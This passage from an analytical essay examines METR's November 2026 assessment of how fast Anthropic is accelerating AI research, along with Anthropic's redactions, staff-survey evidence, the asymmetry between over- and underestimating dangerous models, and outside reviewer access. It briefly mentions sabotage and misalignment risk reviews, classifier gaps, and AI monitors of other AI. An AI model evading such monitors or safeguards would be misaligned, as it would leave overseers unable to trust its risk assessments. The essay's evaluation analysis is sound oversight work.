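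METR published that review on November 5 with a larger study of how fast Anthropic was progressing. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the study for eleven weeks, interviewing about 15 Anthropic employees and examining internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. These tasks have clear instructions and a result that a program or another model can grade.

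The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks. Anthropic's scores on it rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the factor fell to 1.4. One possible reason is that Anthropic's earlier scores understated its progress, which would make the later rise look too steep.

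METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the current acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it. The blogger nostalgebraist disputes this explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's pace also roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and nobody credited AI agents then because they weren't yet good enough. Anthropic's pace didn't change until late 2025, so it may have been getting the same one-time boost from reasoning models a year later.

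This objection doesn't affect METR's estimate of the pace, but it matters for the threshold, which requires AI to be a plausible cause. METR accepts that other factors probably played a large part in late 2025, but thinks AI became the main cause later. Outsiders can't judge this answer because Anthropic removed METR's reasons for it.

### What Anthropic removed, and what it then announced

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The removed material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, details of possible bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. METR could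 publish its main conclusions and list the kinds of evidence removed, but readers had to rely on METR's judgment more than METR would have liked.

Anthropic's reason for the redactions is credible, since rivals would benefit from knowing what made Anthropic faster. But outsiders can't check it, and a company hiding embarrassing evidence could give the same reason. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to verify, and wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

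Some of the evidence that did appear came from staff opinion. In informal polls on Slack, the company's chat system, employees voted with emoji and put the speed-up in their own work from the best internal model at about 12 times on average. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this study, argues that a figure of that size may fit a doubling of overall progress. As in Greenblatt's formula, faster research speeds up only part of progress, so Cotra thinks algorithms must improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the total. And if researchers' labor and computing power for experiments matter equally, labor must speed up by the square of that:

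*2² = 4 to 3² = 9*

Good ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra raises the estimate to about 10, close to the staff's 12.

The match is weak evidence, because almost any answer from the staff would have fitted METR's range. METR wouldn't have been surprised by an overall factor as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. If research accounts for two-thirds of progress, as Greenblatt assumed, that range implies that research is going 1.45 to 4 times as fast. Squaring those research speeds gives a labor speed-up of 2.1 to 16, before any allowance for ideas getting harder to find.

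The comparison casts more doubt on Anthropic's own earlier reasoning. When discussing the Mythos Preview poll, the company thought that staff would need to become about 40 times as productive to double the pace of progress. If METR is right about both the pace and its cause, and the staff aren't greatly underrating their speed-up, that figure was much too high and Anthropic was closer to its threshold than it thought.

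Many outsiders made the same mistake. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had expected a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 about six weeks before METR's report.

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and it first wrote in a prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10 it announced that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of ...", rather than on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, it had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner (2026) notes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that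 both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

Cotra thinks the observed pace alone already meets the threshold. Whether it does depends partly on the baseline. METR compared the current pace with a 19-month average, while the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. If that rate was 20% above METR's average, progress at twice the average is only 1.67 times the fastest rate.

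Anthropic based its announcement on forecasts by people who know its unreleased models. A warning threshold is supposed to work before the danger arrives, so it can't wait for observed proof, even though outsiders who distrust insiders' optimism might discount these forecasts.

### Which mistakes are dangerous

If staff overestimate a model's dangerous abilities, the company's warning is exaggerated, but its safety margin is wider than necessary. Underestimating those abilities may lead the company to call a dangerous model safe.

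In an invented example, a company assesses 1,000 models, of which 100 are dangerous. Staff who tend to overestimate models raise the alarm on 95 of the dangerous ones and 360 of the 900 safe ones. Staff who tend to underestimate models raise it on 50 of the dangerous ones and 45 of the safe ones.

| Staff tendency | Dangerous models cleared | False alarms | Share of cleared models that are dangerous |
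|---|---|---|---|
| Overestimate | 5 | 360 | 0.9% |
| Underestimate | 50 | 45 | 5.5% |

The overestimators miss 45 fewer dangerous models but raise 315 more false alarms. They are the better group to ask when missing a dangerous model is more than seven times as bad as a false alarm (315 divided by 45), as it surely is if the model could cause a catastrophe. The example also shows that a finding of low risk is more convincing when it comes from people who tend to be impressed by models.

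False alarms delay useful products and make people less likely to believe the next warning, as happened when critics of the restrictions on Mythos brought up GPT-2.

Overestimation can also be unsafe, because staff who overestimate a safeguard, or an AI system that monitors other AI systems, will leave too small a safety margin. In August Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap, which it hadn't noticed earlier, in one of its classifiers, the automated filters that look for dangerous requests. It revised its assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons.

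A company benefits from making a model sound powerful when selling it, but from making it sound limited when arguing that it is safe to release. The same employees can supply evidence for both claims. In the Opus 4.6 survey, Anthropic's employees reported that the model made them 2.5 times as productive and that it couldn't replace a junior colleague. Those answers can both be true, but a company under pressure to release a model would have reason to question reports of its limits less closely than reports of its strengths.

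Nothing METR published shows that Anthropic deliberately understated the acceleration in August. Anthropic may have wanted to keep precise figures from its rivals, or thought that "not yet by a factor of 2" was a fair summary of an estimate just under two. The November announcement is also hard to read as an admission, since investors might see faster progress as good news. A company may also face lawsuits if it hides a known risk from its investors, so it has a reason to be candid with them that it doesn't have when writing a voluntary risk report.

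### Better evidence than a quick staff survey

Companies could improve these assessments by recording staff forecasts before anyone tries a model. Staff could write down what share of a fixed list of tasks they expect the model to complete alone, answer again after a day and after a month of using it, and then see the measured result. The changes between answers would show how using the model affects people's judgment, and the results over several releases would show whose judgment to trust. This might take each person an hour or two. The record would build up slowly, because people tend to make similar errors about the same model, and it would help little with the first few models assessed. Staff also hear about a model before they use it, so excitement will still affect their first answers.

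Blind comparisons deal with that excitement more directly. A company could randomly assign employees the new or previous model without telling them which, and ask them to rate the results. Nobody would have to work without AI, the condition that led many developers to avoid METR's second productivity trial. But experienced users may recognize a model by its speed or style, so the company should ask them to guess which they used. If they guess right much more than half the time, the comparison wasn't blind.

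Detecting a modest improvement also takes a lot of work. If the old model succeeds at 50% of tasks and the new one at 60%, a study needs about 385 tasks per model for an 80% chance of finding the difference at the usual significance level. If 16 people split these tasks and each task takes two hours, each person would spend about 96 hours, though most of this could be work they had to do anyway. Even then, the study would show only that the new model is better than the old one, which is little evidence of whether it is dangerous.

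Measuring output can avoid the bias that comes from asking people how they feel. The eightfold rise in code at Anthropic was useful for this reason, but METR's analysis showed that any productivity estimate based on it depends on how much the extra code is worth. METR has recommended that Anthropic also track how efficient its algorithms are and how much it spends on each part of its research, because these may change before a new model appears. Such figures are commercially sensitive, so companies may keep them secret, and Anthropic redacted much of this kind of evidence in November.

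Managers see what a team finishes, so they can correct for employees who mistake a pleasant day's work for a productive one. They can also judge value, which METR's survey defined partly by what a person's team or leadership would find valuable. But they see less of how the work was done, and they may have promised results that depend on the new model. In Section's survey, executives reported saving far more time with AI than ordinary employees did, so senior people don't always give modest estimates. Companies could partly solve these problems by having managers from other teams rate finished projects without knowing which model the team used. The main drawback is that this takes managers' time, and the ratings come too late for a decision about release if projects last for months.

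Of these methods, blind comparisons and measured output reduce overestimation the most. But none of them stops a company from asking a leading question or leaving out an awkward answer. Preventing this requires someone outside the company to see the original questions and responses, as METR did with the Opus 4.6 survey.

### Outside reviewers with staff-level access

METR's access to Anthropic has grown since a pilot in 2025. Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), so METR could see what the public wouldn't. Later reviews varied a lot in depth. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight.

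| METR's review | What METR worked from | Anthropic's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Automated R&D, May 2026 | The February report, a private supplement and correspondence | Could veto or redact; redacted nothing |
| Misalignment, October 2026 | The internal version of the August report only | Could veto or redact; redacted nothing |
| Pace of AI research, November 2026 | Eleven weeks of internal data and about 15 interviews | Could redact; removed most of the most informative evidence |

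Anthropic redacted nothing from the two reviews that mainly assessed its written arguments, but it redacted a great deal from the one that drew on its research data. More access gave METR a better answer, but the redactions left the public less able to check it. Mowshowitz, repeating a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper, wants Congress to subpoena the full report. A less drastic option would be to let a second group of reviewers see the same evidence and publish whether they agree.

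Deep reviews take a lot of work and time. The November study took about 27 person-weeks, not counting Anthropic's staff time. METR found that Anthropic's July 15 models had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold, but did not publish this finding until 16 weeks after that date.

Reviewers can also come to depend on the company. METR takes no payment from Anthropic, but it accepts free usage, and it acknowledged that criticizing redactions could affect its future access. One member of the November team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Partway through the review, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and capabilities, a decision that a reviewer with a legal right to the data would not have to accept.

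Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei called in September for placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, and OpenAI CEO Sam Altman supported giving them access similar to an employee's. Brinsa's source list includes an October Reuters report that Anthropic had granted METR such access to its models.

Staff-level access could give reviewers the staff's biases as well as their information. METR neither asked for nor received the chance to try Anthropic's unreleased models for the November study, so excitement from first use can't have directly affected its conclusions. But it spent eleven weeks talking to people who had used them, and could have picked up their views, much as Google's employees came to bet like the colleagues who sat near them. On the other hand, the METR team started out expecting little acceleration, and nostalgebraist sees the change of pace in late 2025 even in scores for public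 models. The team therefore probably changed its mind more because of the evidence than because of these conversations.

If outside testers get a model for only a few days, try whatever tasks come to mind and report their impressions, they are as likely as any new user to be overly impressed. A fixed set of tests protects them from this, but brief access still makes them more likely to miss what the model can do. Suppose only one in 50 ways of prompting a model and connecting it to tools reveals a dangerous ability. A tester with time to try ten at random has an 18% chance of finding it, while one with time for 100 has an 87% chance.

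A short test tends to understate risk, which is the most dangerous kind of error. Apollo Research declined to give a formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because it had too little time. That left a gap in the system card, but a reassuring result from a rushed test would have been worse.
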